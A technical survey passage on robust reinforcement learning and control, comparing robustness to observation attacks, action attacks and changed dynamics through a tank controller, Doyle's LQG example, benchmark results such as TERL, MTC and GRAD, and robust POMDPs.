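McMahan and colleagues demonstrate their methods on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach the opposite corner and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The attacker can interfere only in two areas near the edges. The ordinary optimal policy earns 3 without an attack. The best attack on the observation reduces this to −100, the best attack on the true state to 0, and the best attack on the action to −160. The defended policy takes an equally short route between the two vulnerable areas and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. It succeeds by avoiding the places where the attacker can act, which would be impossible if the attacker could act everywhere.

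### Who moves second in a robust MDP

Robust MDPs make similar assumptions about the order of moves. *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) describes an sa-rectangular robust MDP as a game in which the environment picks the transition probabilities after the agent chooses its action. The environment can base its choice on the history, the current state and that action. But as Grand-Clément points out, the agent cannot observe the environment's past choices, whereas players in a standard stochastic game see each other's earlier moves.

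Designers often mean something weaker, such as a floor whose friction is unknown but constant. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) restates a distinction that Iyengar drew in 2005 for sa-rectangular sets. A static adversary must use the same transition probabilities each time a state and action recur, while a dynamic adversary may change them. The worst-case value is the same in both models if the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. This no longer holds when the policy can change over time, because the agent can then learn about fixed transition probabilities from early transitions and adapt, as the walking robot did when it slipped on its first step.

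The adversary's timing can also enlarge an uncertainty set that the designer meant to be small. Even if the set contains only a fully dry floor and a fully wet one, an adversary that chooses again at every step, after seeing the state, can make the floor wet in some places and dry in others. Grand-Clément shows that this problem is equivalent to a robust MDP with the rectangular version of the original set.

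In the replacement model, the agent and the adversary reach the same value whichever commits first, but the order in which they learn can still affect performance in training. Tessler and colleagues normally updated the agent's network several times for each adversary update, and performance fell when they reversed the ratio. They suggest that the agent received too few updates in the same number of training steps, or that the stronger adversary pushed training towards a poor solution sooner.

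### Conditions and losses

The table lists each rewriting, the condition under which it is valid, and what a designer gives up by using it.

| Rewriting | Condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced action as a change in transitions | The kernel and the reward follow the same replacement action | None. Some deterministic policy is optimal |
| Averaged action as a change in transitions | The set reflects whether the adversary sees the agent's action | None, but the best policy may be random if the adversary does not see the action |
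| False observation as a change in transitions | The policy is fixed and the set is computed from it | None for evaluating that policy. The set is not valid for other policies |
| False observation as a replaced action | Each action keeps at least a share 1 − α of its probability | The set includes attacks that no false reading can cause, and the guarantee is empty if α = 1 |
| False observation as a total variation ball | The policy is fixed, and the ball surrounds its average next-state distribution | The ball includes next states that no action can reach |
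| Changed dynamics as an action attack | The new next-state distribution is a mixture that the adversary can produce from the available actions | Changes such as stronger gravity on a joint without a motor are not covered |
| Changed dynamics as a false observation | The policy chooses the required mixture of actions for some state in B(s) | Smoother policies leave fewer dynamics changes covered |

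## Why robustness to one error can fail against the other

Observation attacks and changes in dynamics can have the same effect only under restrictive conditions, so a policy can be robust to one and fragile to the other. A single equation can show this.

### A controller that ignores its thermometer

Suppose a controller keeps a tank of liquid at a target temperature. If x is the number of degrees above the target and u is the heating or cooling applied, the temperature follows

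x_next = ax + u.

With a = 0.9, the tank loses a tenth of any deviation at each step without help. The controller responds in proportion to its reading, u = −k(x + δ), where δ is the thermometer's error and never exceeds ε in either direction. Substituting gives

x_next = (a − k)x − kδ.

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by |a − k| and adds at most kε. Over many steps the additions form a geometric series, kε(1 + |a − k| + |a − k|² + …), so the lasting deviation is at most

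kε / (1 − |a − k|).

Now suppose the thermometer is perfect but the model is wrong. A chemical reaction in the tank gives off heat as it warms, which raises a by Δ. Deviations still die out as long as a + Δ − k is below 1, so the controller tolerates any increase below 1 − a + k, or 0.1 + k.

| k | Lasting deviation caused by the thermometer | Largest tolerated increase in a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
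| 0.4 | 0.8ε | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9ε | 1.0 |

The controller with k = 0 never acts on its reading, so no thermometer error can affect it. Its observation certificate is therefore perfect, per step and for the whole trajectory, but it has the smallest margin against a change in the dynamics. If a rises to 1.05, its deviation doubles about every 14 steps, while the controller with k = 0.4 still removes 35% of any deviation at each step.

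### A tank that heats itself

The result is different if the tank is unstable without control. With a = 1.2, a deviation then grows by a fifth at each step, and any k of 0.2 or less lets it grow forever.

| k | Lasting deviation caused by the thermometer | Largest tolerated increase in a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3ε | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2ε | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.33ε | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.0 |

Both columns improve together until k reaches 1.2. A weak controller adds less error at each step but also removes less of the error that has built up. Beyond 1.2 the controller overcorrects. At k = 1.6, the lasting deviation is 2.67ε, and if a fell by more than 0.6, the temperature would swing back and forth by growing amounts.

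For k up to a, the lasting deviation is kε/(k + 1 − a). This rises with k if a is below 1, falls with k if a is above 1, and equals ε for every k if a is exactly 1. Whether the two kinds of robustness conflict therefore depends on the system, and it can also depend on the model error. If a designer believes that a is 0.9 but it is really 1.2, they would choose a small k from the first table to limit the effect of the thermometer error, but the second table shows that a small k increases that effect.

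### Doyle's example

The tank's controller only scales its reading. A more capable controller estimates the state from past readings and commands, and the best such controller can be extremely sensitive to errors in the dynamics.

The standard setting is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and Gaussian noise in both the process and the sensors. Its optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state and a feedback rule that treats the estimate as the true state. When the controller observes the true state directly, the optimal rule has guaranteed margins of 60° in phase and 6 dB in gain. The phase margin determines how much delay the loop can tolerate, and 6 dB is a factor of two in actuator strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there is no such guarantee once the filter is in the loop.

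Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one command u and one sensor reading y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The process noise w has variance σ, and the sensor noise v has variance 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command is −f times the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its predicted reading, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

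Suppose the actuator delivers m times the commanded u. The loop is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is 1 − (m − 1)fd, so m must be less than 1 + 1/(fd).

| q and σ | f and d | Largest tolerated excess in actuator gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% |
| 320 | 20 | 0.25% |

With weights of 60, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong or more than about 7% too weak. Larger weights shrink the margin towards zero, and even tiny weights leave it below 6.25%. If the controller measured both state variables exactly, feedback with the same f = 10 would stabilize the loop for any actuator with more than a fifth of its nominal strength.

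This fragility arises partly from how the filter corrects its estimates when a measurement differs from the prediction. In the model, noise pushes both variables equally, so the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount. An actuator that is too strong pushes only x₂, so this correction is wrong, and the feedback rule acts on it with a high gain.

### The same fragility in a learned policy

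*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) tests whether reinforcement learning reproduces this problem. An LQG problem is a POMDP with continuous states, so a learning algorithm can search for a good controller without the equations. The paper uses a version of Doyle's system that acts every 0.1 seconds, with weights of 1,000. The optimal controller tolerates an actuator that is 2% too weak but only 0.07% too strong.

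Venkataraman and Seiler trained a policy with a two-number memory and four adjustable parameters, running gradient ascent from 30,000 random points and keeping the best result. Its cost was about 8% above the optimum, and it tolerated an actuator up to 3.7% too weak or 1.1% too strong. It was slightly less fragile than the optimal policy, but ordinary differences between two robots of the same type could still destabilize it. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly, whereas a real learning algorithm would have to estimate them from many runs, so the fragility came from the objective rather than a shortage of data.

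Adding more process noise in training makes the margins smaller in this example. In the formula for Doyle's version, this happens because a larger σ raises d, which lowers 1/(fd). Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied each command by 1 + δ, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b, which is domain randomization applied to the strength of the actuator. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, both the stability margin and the cost grew. The same happened on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, where the optimal controller also had a small margin.

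Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, supply some theory for this kind of repair. Suppose a loop multiplies the deviation by c + δₜ at each step, where δₜ is fresh noise with mean 0 and variance α. The expected squared deviation dies out only if c² + α is below 1. If it does, the loop without noise also tolerates any constant error in c of up to

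√(c² + α) − |c|.

In the tank with a = 0.9, c is 0.9 − k. Noise with variance 0.75 in a would give every controller with k of 0.4 or less an infinite expected cost, so training would rule out the controller that ignores its thermometer (k = 0). A controller with k = 0.5 would have a finite expected cost. The formula guarantees it a margin of 0.55, and its true margin is 0.6.

Ordinary process noise has no such effect because its size does not depend on the deviation. It makes every controller perform worse but cannot make a stable loop unstable. The scalar guarantee assumes the controller reads the temperature exactly. Doyle's system has a noisy sensor, so the guarantee does not apply there, and the evidence that random actuator strength helps comes from the experiments.

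### Smooth policies

The first tank example also proves that acting alike in nearby states does not guarantee robustness to changed dynamics, a point Li and colleagues make without a theorem. The controller with k = 0 is as smooth as a policy can be, yet it fails when a rises by just over 0.1.

In the unstable tank, a smoother policy can even be less robust to false readings. A false reading changes the command by at most kε. Reducing k from 1.2 to 0.3 cuts that change from 1.2ε to 0.3ε, but it raises the lasting deviation from 1.2ε to 3ε and lowers the tolerated increase in a from 1.0 to 0.1. A penalty on the one-step change in the command favours the smaller k because it doesn't account for how the deviation builds up over later steps.

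Smoothness does protect against some changes in dynamics. If the actuator in the first tank is m times as strong as expected, deviations die out only while mk is below 1.9. A controller with k = 1.6 fails once the actuator is about 19% too strong, while one with k = 0.9 tolerates slightly more than double the expected strength. The controller with k = 0 sends no commands, so actuator strength does not affect it. A smooth policy can thus tolerate a machine that responds too strongly, but it does poorly when a stronger response is needed.

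This problem remains even when the neighbouring states are chosen more carefully. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) treats two states as similar if noise could have produced either of them from the same previous state, and proves that such states lie within a bounded distance of each other. This ties the smoothing to the system's real transitions. But a floor with less grip can lead to states that those transitions never produce. Even inside the neighbourhood, smoothness only makes the actions similar, and all of them can be too weak.

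### Random policies

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state. For a policy π in state s, it is −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds a multiple of this entropy to the reward at every step.

Entropy and smoothness are independent. A policy that always brakes is perfectly smooth and has zero entropy. Another policy might choose between two actions with equal probability in one state, and between two other actions with equal probability in the neighbouring state. Its entropy is log 2 in both states, yet the total variation distance between the two action distributions is 1, the maximum.

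Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that entropy gives some protection against changed dynamics. They compare the nominal kernel p with a changed kernel p̃ by adding up, over the steps of a run,

log Σ p(s'|s,a) / p̃(s'|s,a),

where the inner sum covers all actions and next states. This quantity is large when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. If its average is at most a budget ε, then for positive rewards and runs of T steps

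worst-case return ≥ T · exp(J − ε),

where J is the maximum entropy objective under the nominal kernel. J uses a pessimistic reward, (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state. For a given budget, a policy with more entropy has a higher guaranteed return, other things being equal.

(The published inequality omits −ε. Take a task with a single state, ten steps, a reward of 5 per step and two equally likely actions. The return is always 50, but the published bound is 51,200. With ε = 10 log 2, the value that the paper's own lemma gives, the corrected bound is exactly 50.)

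The guarantee can be very loose. If the policy in that task instead chooses its actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the return is still 50, but the bound drops to about 1.3. The comparison also gives a positive number when the dynamics have not changed, so part of the budget is used to cover the nominal kernel. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward requires knowledge of the dynamics unless the randomness in them is the same everywhere, and that the theorem may not cover the sets of kernels that other robust methods use.

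Their experiments show more clearly when entropy helps. In one task, a simulated robot had to push a puck to a goal, and they added an obstacle only at test time. Standard training had produced a single route, which almost always ran into the obstacle. The maximum entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time for small displacements, only the maximum entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither did beyond that. On tasks with altered masses, maximum entropy training performed about as well as Tessler and colleagues' action-robust methods, or better, provided the weight on entropy was large. With small weights, the benefit largely disappeared.

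In all these cases, the policy benefited from having several ways to do the task. The tank can be controlled in only one way, by cooling it when it is too warm. With a quadratic cost, the best maximum entropy policy for the tank adds random noise to the command −kx, and the best k does not depend on the weight on entropy. The noise does not change the tolerated increase in a.

### Model error as a feedback disturbance

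Control engineers responded to examples like Doyle's by making the model error part of the design problem. In H-infinity control, a block Δ represents all of the model error. It receives a signal from the system, such as the current deviation, and returns a disturbance that acts on the system. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) describes the gap between simulation and reality in this way.

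The H-infinity norm of a block is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its total energy. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the norm of Δ is at most 1/γ and the norm of the controlled system, from disturbance to output, is below γ. A signal then shrinks each time it goes round the loop, so it dies out.

For the tank, the norm from a disturbance to the temperature is 1/(1 − |a − k|), so the theorem allows any Δ smaller than 1 − |a − k|. With a = 0.9, this limit is 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the three controllers in the first table, which matches the margins found directly. The theorem also covers errors with memory, such as a heater lag that the model omits. The norm from the thermometer's error to the temperature is k/(1 − |a − k|), the same factor as in the lasting deviation. A designer can therefore impose both kinds of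 robustness as limits on amplification in the same loop.

MIT's lecture notes *Robustness to Modeling Errors* derive a related condition for relative errors by gradually changing the nominal model into the true one. The loop can become unstable only by crossing the stability boundary, which it cannot do if the relative error is small enough at every frequency.

Cui and colleagues connect this guarantee to a learnable objective by minimizing the exponential criterion, the risk-sensitive objective discussed earlier, for linear systems with quadratic costs. The resulting controller meets the small-gain condition. It is also the best response to an opponent that chooses the disturbance and is penalized by γ² times the disturbance's squared size. Their algorithm learns the worst disturbance in an inner loop and the controller in an outer loop, and they prove that it ends near the optimum if the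 errors in each learning step are small.

That guarantee assumes that the controller sees the true state, and a stable loop can still deviate a lot when the sensor is wrong. Suppose the tank's nominal a is 0.9, but the true value may differ by up to 0.3 in either direction. A controller with k = 0.25 meets the small-gain condition, and under the nominal model a thermometer error causes a lasting deviation of at most 0.71ε. If the true value is 1.2, the loop is still stable, but the deviation can reach 5ε. Over the whole range of a, the best choice is k = 0.9, which keeps the deviation below 1.29ε, whereas under the nominal model alone the best choice was to ignore the thermometer.

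## Experiments that test one policy against several kinds of error

For the tank, a little algebra shows whether resisting a thermometer error helps or hurts when the dynamics change. A neural network that controls a simulated robot is too complicated for that, so researchers have to train a policy and then test it with errors in its observations, actions and dynamics. But Gu and colleagues note that earlier work on robust training typically dealt with one type of disturbance at a time.

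### A benchmark with a disturbance at every point

Users of the Robust Gymnasium benchmark choose a task, one or more of four disturbances (to the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment), and a schedule for applying them, such as every step, every fiftieth step or only after training. Some tasks support only some of the disturbances. Any of the four can be random or adversarial. Changes to the environment can also be internal, such as a longer robot torso, or external, such as stronger wind or a second robot arm in the way.

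The published experiments use only part of this design. On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the states or actions of a PPO agent. Returns fell faster when the noise was added only after training than when the agent had trained with it. They studied changed environments with other algorithms and tasks, such as Ant with varying gravity and wind. They did not test any single policy against all four disturbances. The single-agent experiments used three random seeds (independent training runs), and the paper plots the results as curves without a table of returns.

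### Rewarding predictable behaviour

In three other papers, the agent trains in an undisturbed simulator and receives a reward for behaving predictably, in the hope that this protects against every kind of error.

The earliest, by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charges the agent for the information it takes from its observations. An encoder φ turns each state s into a short code z, and a model m predicts the next code from the current code and action. The method, RPC, replaces the reward with

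r + λ[log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁)],

where λ is the price of information. The agent pays for what a new observation tells it, minus what it could have predicted. It can save by choosing behaviour that needs less watching. For example, a car that leaves a large gap to the car in front needs fewer observations than one that tailgates.

A policy that uses no information cannot be misled, but it may perform badly when the dynamics change, like the tank controller with k = 0. Compression should therefore help with changed dynamics only if the agent keeps the feedback it needs or finds behaviour that needs little feedback, like the cautious driver's.

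*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) introduces TERL, which rewards predictable actions by adding a multiple of log q(aₜ|zₜ,zₜ₊₁,aₜ₋₁) to the reward. Here q is a network that predicts each action from the previous action and the codes before and after the predicted action.

A related method, MTC, rewards whole trajectories whose parts predict one another. It comes from You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, who use the total correlation

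C(x₁;…;xₙ) = E log [p(x₁,…,xₙ) / (p(x₁)···p(xₙ))].

Total correlation is 0 for two independent coin tosses and log 2 for two fair coins that always match. A regular gait has a high total correlation because each stride can be predicted from the one before. MTC optimizes a lower bound on total correlation that is always negative, so the bound is useful for training but not for measuring the correlation.

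TERL and MTC both extend soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum entropy algorithm. The researchers trained 20 seeds per task for a million steps, then tested the policies with noisy observations, noisy actions and altered body masses. They used six tasks for TERL, including two with humanoid robots, and eight for MTC.

For TERL, the table gives the percentage of each method's undisturbed return that remained under the largest disturbances. The paper's captions label these figures "drops", but they are the percentages that remained. LZ-SAC is an older method that rewards easily compressed action sequences.

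| Disturbance | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass × 0.5 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| Body mass × 1.5 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Action noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
| Observation noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.7 |

### A better policy or a more robust one

You and colleagues also report returns divided by the best method's return on each task. With action noise of 0.3, TERL scores 0.89 on this scale and RPC scores 0.56. The gap comes from TERL's higher returns without noise, where RPC's scores average only 0.62 of TERL's. On the undisturbed Humanoid Walk task, for instance, TERL earns 479 and RPC earns 53. When noise is added, RPC keeps 0.907 of its return, slightly more than TERL does, which brings its score to 0.56 (0.62 × 0.907).

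RPC's comparison with SAC supports the same conclusion. RPC kept a larger share of its original return than SAC did in all 15 test conditions, but SAC's average return was higher in each one because SAC started from a better policy.

The share of its undisturbed return that a policy keeps can also be misleading, because a robot that never gets off the ground has no performance to lose when its sensors fail. The published shares also appear to be ratios of averages over all six tasks, since that calculation reproduces the normalized returns. If so, RPC's share mainly describes the four easier tasks, because the two humanoid tasks make up only about 8% of its undisturbed total, compared with a third of TERL's.

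The best way to avoid this problem is to compare policies that earn similar returns without disturbance. In You and colleagues' experiments, MTC earned 983 and SAC 985 on Walker Stand without disturbance. MTC still did better than SAC under observation noise, action noise and large mass changes. When the researchers required more total correlation on this task, the undisturbed return stayed the same and robustness to all three disturbances improved. This is good evidence that one change in training can help against all three kinds of error, at least on one simple task.

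On Cheetah Run, MTC's advantage over SAC held for fewer kinds of error. It did better under action noise and mass changes but about the same under observation noise. Over all eight tasks, MTC led under small mass changes but not large ones.

### A common scale

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced SAC's return by about 22% when added to the observations and 2% when added to the actions. Actions range from −1 to 1, while observations contain positions and speeds with their own ranges, so the two losses don't measure SAC's relative robustness to observation and action errors. The MTC tests also distort the comparison by clipping noisy commands to the allowed range, so half of the noise has no effect when a robot is already pushing at full strength.

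One remedy is to measure each disturbance by how much it lowers the return of a reference policy trained without disturbances. A researcher would find the size of each disturbance that halves this policy's return, then test every other policy at those sizes. If returns can be negative, as on HalfCheetah, the target should instead be halfway between the reference policy's undisturbed return and the return of a policy that does nothing.

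The TERL tests are too mild for this, because SAC never lost half of its return. A loss of 10% works instead. Linear interpolation between the published values gives the size of each disturbance that costs SAC 10%, and the shares that the other methods keep at that size:

| Disturbance | Size that costs SAC 10% | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 0.043 | 92% | 91% | 83% |
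| Action noise | 0.285 | 91% | 91% | 70% |
| Lighter body | 24% lighter | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Heavier body | 30% heavier | 93% | 92% | 91% |

On this scale, LZ-SAC is as robust as SAC to changed mass but loses three times as much under action noise. A test of changed mass alone would not have shown that weakness. TERL improves on SAC by one to four points, with the largest gains under changed mass. The published shares have no error bars, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

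The scale depends on the reference policy and the task, so researchers would have to recompute it whenever either changes. It also doesn't measure how likely each error is. A robot that is 24% lighter than its model may be much rarer than a sensor with noise of 0.043, or much more common.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

A policy that copes with random noise may still fail against an attacker. Suppose a motor command responds to d observed numbers with sensitivities g₁, …, g_d. Independent noise of standard deviation σ on each number changes the command by a random amount with standard deviation

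σ√(g₁² + … + g_d²).

An attacker who can move each number by σ chooses every sign to push the same way, and changes the command by

σ(|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

If all the sensitivities are equal, the attacker's change is √d times as large. Ant has 111 observed numbers, so the factor is about 10.5.

Over many steps, an attacker can also cause larger deviations than random noise, because the noise partly cancels from one step to the next. In the unstable tank with k = 0.3, thermometer noise with standard deviation σ produces temperature deviations with a standard deviation of about 0.69σ, while an attacker limited to errors of size σ can hold the deviation at 3σ.

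The half-return scale should therefore have separate entries for noise and for attacks. The attack sizes common in the literature are already severe. On the simulated humanoid, the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2020 left standard PPO with 17% of its return, well below half. That attack and a 50% change in mass are not equally hard tests of robustness.

Gu and colleagues compared uniform noise with state changes chosen by a large language model. The language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and returned an altered state, which the program passed to a PPO agent controlling Ant. The agent lost more return under these changes than under uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. The comparison is not quite even. The example code gives the permitted range in the prompt but does not check that the output stays within it, so the language model could have made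 larger changes. The uniform noise is also always positive, so it acts partly as a constant offset of 0.5.

### Errors that persist from step to step

Independent noise and an unrestricted attacker are both unlike many real errors. A gust from the south-east rarely becomes a gust from the north-west 0.05 seconds later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit both the size of a perturbation pₜ and its change between steps:

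‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

ε̄ limits how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. When ε̄ = 0, the perturbation is a constant offset, like a calibration error. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, this limit has no effect, and the attacker is the usual one, limited only by ε. Most of the experiments set ε̄ to ε/5.

How much the second limit weakens an attacker depends on the system. In the unstable tank with k = 1.6, the controller overcorrects, so the most harmful thermometer error switches sign at every step and causes a deviation of 2.67ε, compared with 1.14ε for a constant error. With k = 0.3, the most harmful error is constant, so the limit gives no lasting protection.

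The second limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger, because every attack that satisfies it was also available without it. But Liang and colleagues found that it made learned attacks stronger. When they tested WocaR, a defence against observation attacks, the attacker did the most damage with ε̄ = 0.02 and less as the limit loosened. They explain that a smaller search space makes good attacks easier to find. The attacker with more freedom must therefore have missed stronger attacks that were available to it, as happened in the earlier attacks on HalfCheetah.

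Their own defence, GRAD, trains a population of agents and a population of adversaries:

1. Play every agent against every adversary and record the returns.
2. Find a mixture of agents and a mixture of adversaries such that neither side gains by switching to another member of its population.
3. Train a new agent against the mixture of adversaries, and a new adversary against the mixture of agents.
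4. Add both to the populations and repeat until new members bring no improvement.

The experiments covered Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each setting, the researchers trained agents with ten random seeds, reported the one with median robustness, and trained new adversaries against the finished agent. They trained separate GRAD agents against observation attacks, action attacks and a mixture of both.

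Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD's return was on average 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. On Humanoid, it led by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% under coupled ones. However, GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the task, while the baselines that alternate between training the agent and training the adversary ran for 2 or 10 million. Some of its lead over those baselines may come from longer training.

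Liang and colleagues also changed the physics of three tasks and compared GRAD with RNAC, a method designed for uncertain dynamics, using two kinds of uncertainty set. Each table cell gives the return before and after the change, and the share of the original return that was kept.

| Task and change | GRAD | RNAC, double sampling | RNAC, inaccurate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, leg joint stiffness set to 30 | 3,482 → 2,692 (77%) | 3,502 → 2,359 (67%) | 3,254 → 2,289 (70%) |
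| Walker2d, foot joint stiffness set to 30 | 4,359 → 4,204 (96%) | 4,322 → 4,078 (94%) | 4,248 → 4,129 (97%) |
| HalfCheetah, back actuator limited to 0.5 | 6,047 → 1,369 (23%) | 5,524 → 768 (14%) | 5,569 → 1,143 (21%) |

GRAD has the highest return after every change and keeps the largest share of its return on two of the three tasks. An agent trained against an attacker did at least about as well as agents trained for uncertain dynamics. The paper does not identify the attacker used to train this GRAD agent. It also gives no figures for standard PPO, so the table does not show how much of the robustness came from adversarial training.

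### Training against one error and testing on another

The next table sorts the evidence by the kind of error used in training and in testing. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested, although other papers may have.

| Error in training | Tested on observation errors | Tested on action errors | Tested on changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Noise (You and colleagues) | Noise (You and colleagues) | Mass (You and colleagues) |
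| Observation attacks | Large gains over standard training (Zhang and colleagues) | WocaR did worse than GRAD (Liang and colleagues) | Gains in a 2018 study; mixed evidence from Robosuite (Gu and colleagues) |
| Action attacks | — | Gains over standard training (Tessler and colleagues) | Gains under altered mass in most tasks (Tessler and colleagues) |
| Forces on the body | — | — | Smaller losses under altered mass and friction (Pinto and colleagues) |
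| Varied physics | — | — | Fewer quadrotor crashes (Kim and Sreenath) |

Gu and colleagues tested ATLA on simulated robot arms in Robosuite that had to open a door or lift an object. ATLA, a 2021 method, alternates between training an agent and training an adversary that perturbs its observations. In the tests, the door's position varied together with the height of its handle, and the object's position varied together with its colour. ATLA did worse than RSC, a method designed to resist misleading correlations of this kind. This is weak evidence about how ATLA handles changed dynamics, because the variations were also present in training and changed the starting layout more than the transition dynamics.

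WocaR's result under action attacks is similarly limited. Liang and colleagues plot its returns beside those of GRAD and two action-robust methods, without giving the numerical values. GRAD did better, but it had trained against action attacks, while WocaR was designed for observation attacks.

Some of the gains in the last column may come from better base policies, because the action-robust and force-trained agents beat standard training on some tasks even without a disturbance. Neither comparison shows whether a policy is better everywhere or loses less performance when the mass changes.

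The table has the fewest results on how training with forces or varied physics affects a policy's robustness to false observations. To fill this gap, researchers would need to train the policy in every row with the same learning algorithm and training budget. They would then test each policy under noise and under a newly trained attacker, at the perturbation sizes that halve a reference policy's return, and report both its undisturbed return and the fraction it keeps under perturbation.

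The tank example suggests that whether training against changed dynamics also helps against false observations will depend on the robot. Such training should favour stronger feedback, which increased the effect of a thermometer error in the stable tank and, up to a point, reduced it in the unstable one. If legged robots behave similarly, training with forces or varied physics would help against false observations on balancing tasks such as Hopper, and would help less, or do some harm, on tasks such as Swimmer, where the robot cannot fall over.

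## Planning with uncertain sensors and uncertain dynamics

A designer who trusts neither the sensor nor the transition model can use a robust POMDP. It has the states, actions, rewards and observations of a POMDP, but it replaces the single transition kernel with a set 𝒫 of kernels, and the single observation function with a set 𝒪. The policy may use the whole history of observations and actions, and the designer judges it by its return under the worst pair:

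max over π of min over P in 𝒫 and O in 𝒪 of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | π, P, O].

The literature calls the imaginary opponent that picks P and O "nature". The simpler models are special cases:

| Model | Transition kernels | Observation functions |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP | One | One |
| Robust MDP | A set | One, which always shows the true state |
| SA-MDP | One | Every function that shows only states in B(s) |
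| Robust POMDP | A set | A set |

Each adversary ν in an SA-MDP is one such observation function. The set also contains functions that choose the false state at random, but these do not make the adversary stronger against a fixed memoryless policy.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that uncertainty about observations can always be moved into the transitions, by making the sensor reading part of the state and letting the agent see only that part. Sensor and dynamics errors can then be linked, as when dust both wears out a machine and clouds its sensor. In the three-state ring, no fixed set of transition kernels could replace the observation adversary, but the agent in that replacement model saw the true state, which stays hidden here.

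### A machine that may be worn

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and a worn machine stays worn. A sound machine wears out with probability w per step, where w is between 0.1 and 0.2. A sensor reports the machine's condition correctly with probability c, between 0.8 and 0.9. The machine starts sound and runs for one step, and then the sensor reads "worn". The probability that the machine really is worn is

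b = wc / [wc + (1 − w)(1 − c)].

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| w = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The agent cannot observe nature's choice of w and c, so it has a range of beliefs, from 0.31 to 0.69, whereas in an ordinary POMDP it would have a single belief.

After the reading, the odds that the machine is worn are w/(1 − w) times c/(1 − c). The first factor, the odds before the reading, is between 1/9 and 1/4, and the second is between 4 and 9, so the odds after the reading are between 4/9 and 9/4. The highest possible odds are therefore about 5 times the lowest, compared with 2.25 times if only one of w and c were uncertain.

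How much one uncertainty matters depends on the other. If the operator overhauls the machine whenever b exceeds 0.4, this reading leads to an overhaul at every sensor accuracy in the interval when w is above 1/7, but the accuracy can change the decision when w is below 1/7. A more accurate sensor raises b after "worn" and lowers it after "sound", so no single value of c is the pessimistic one for both readings.

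Planning against the worst belief after each reading can give a different plan from solving the robust POMDP. Suppose an overhaul costs 6, running a worn machine costs 10, and running a sound one costs nothing. An operator who sees "worn" and assumes a belief of 0.69 expects running to cost 6.9, so they choose the overhaul. Before any reading, the rule "overhaul after 'worn'" has a worst expected cost of 2.32, at w = 0.2 and c = 0.8. Never overhauling has a worst expected cost of 2, so it is the robust plan. The operator's belief assumes an accurate sensor, which makes the reading convincing, but the rule's expected cost is highest with an inaccurate sensor, which causes many needless overhauls.

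### Fixed once or chosen again

Suppose the machine runs for a second step without an overhaul, and the sensor now reads "sound". If w and c are unknown but constant, b lies between 0.12 and 0.27. If w and c can change at each step, b lies between 0.06 and 0.43. b can reach 0.43 only if the sensor was more accurate when it read "worn" than when it read "sound", which a constant c rules out.

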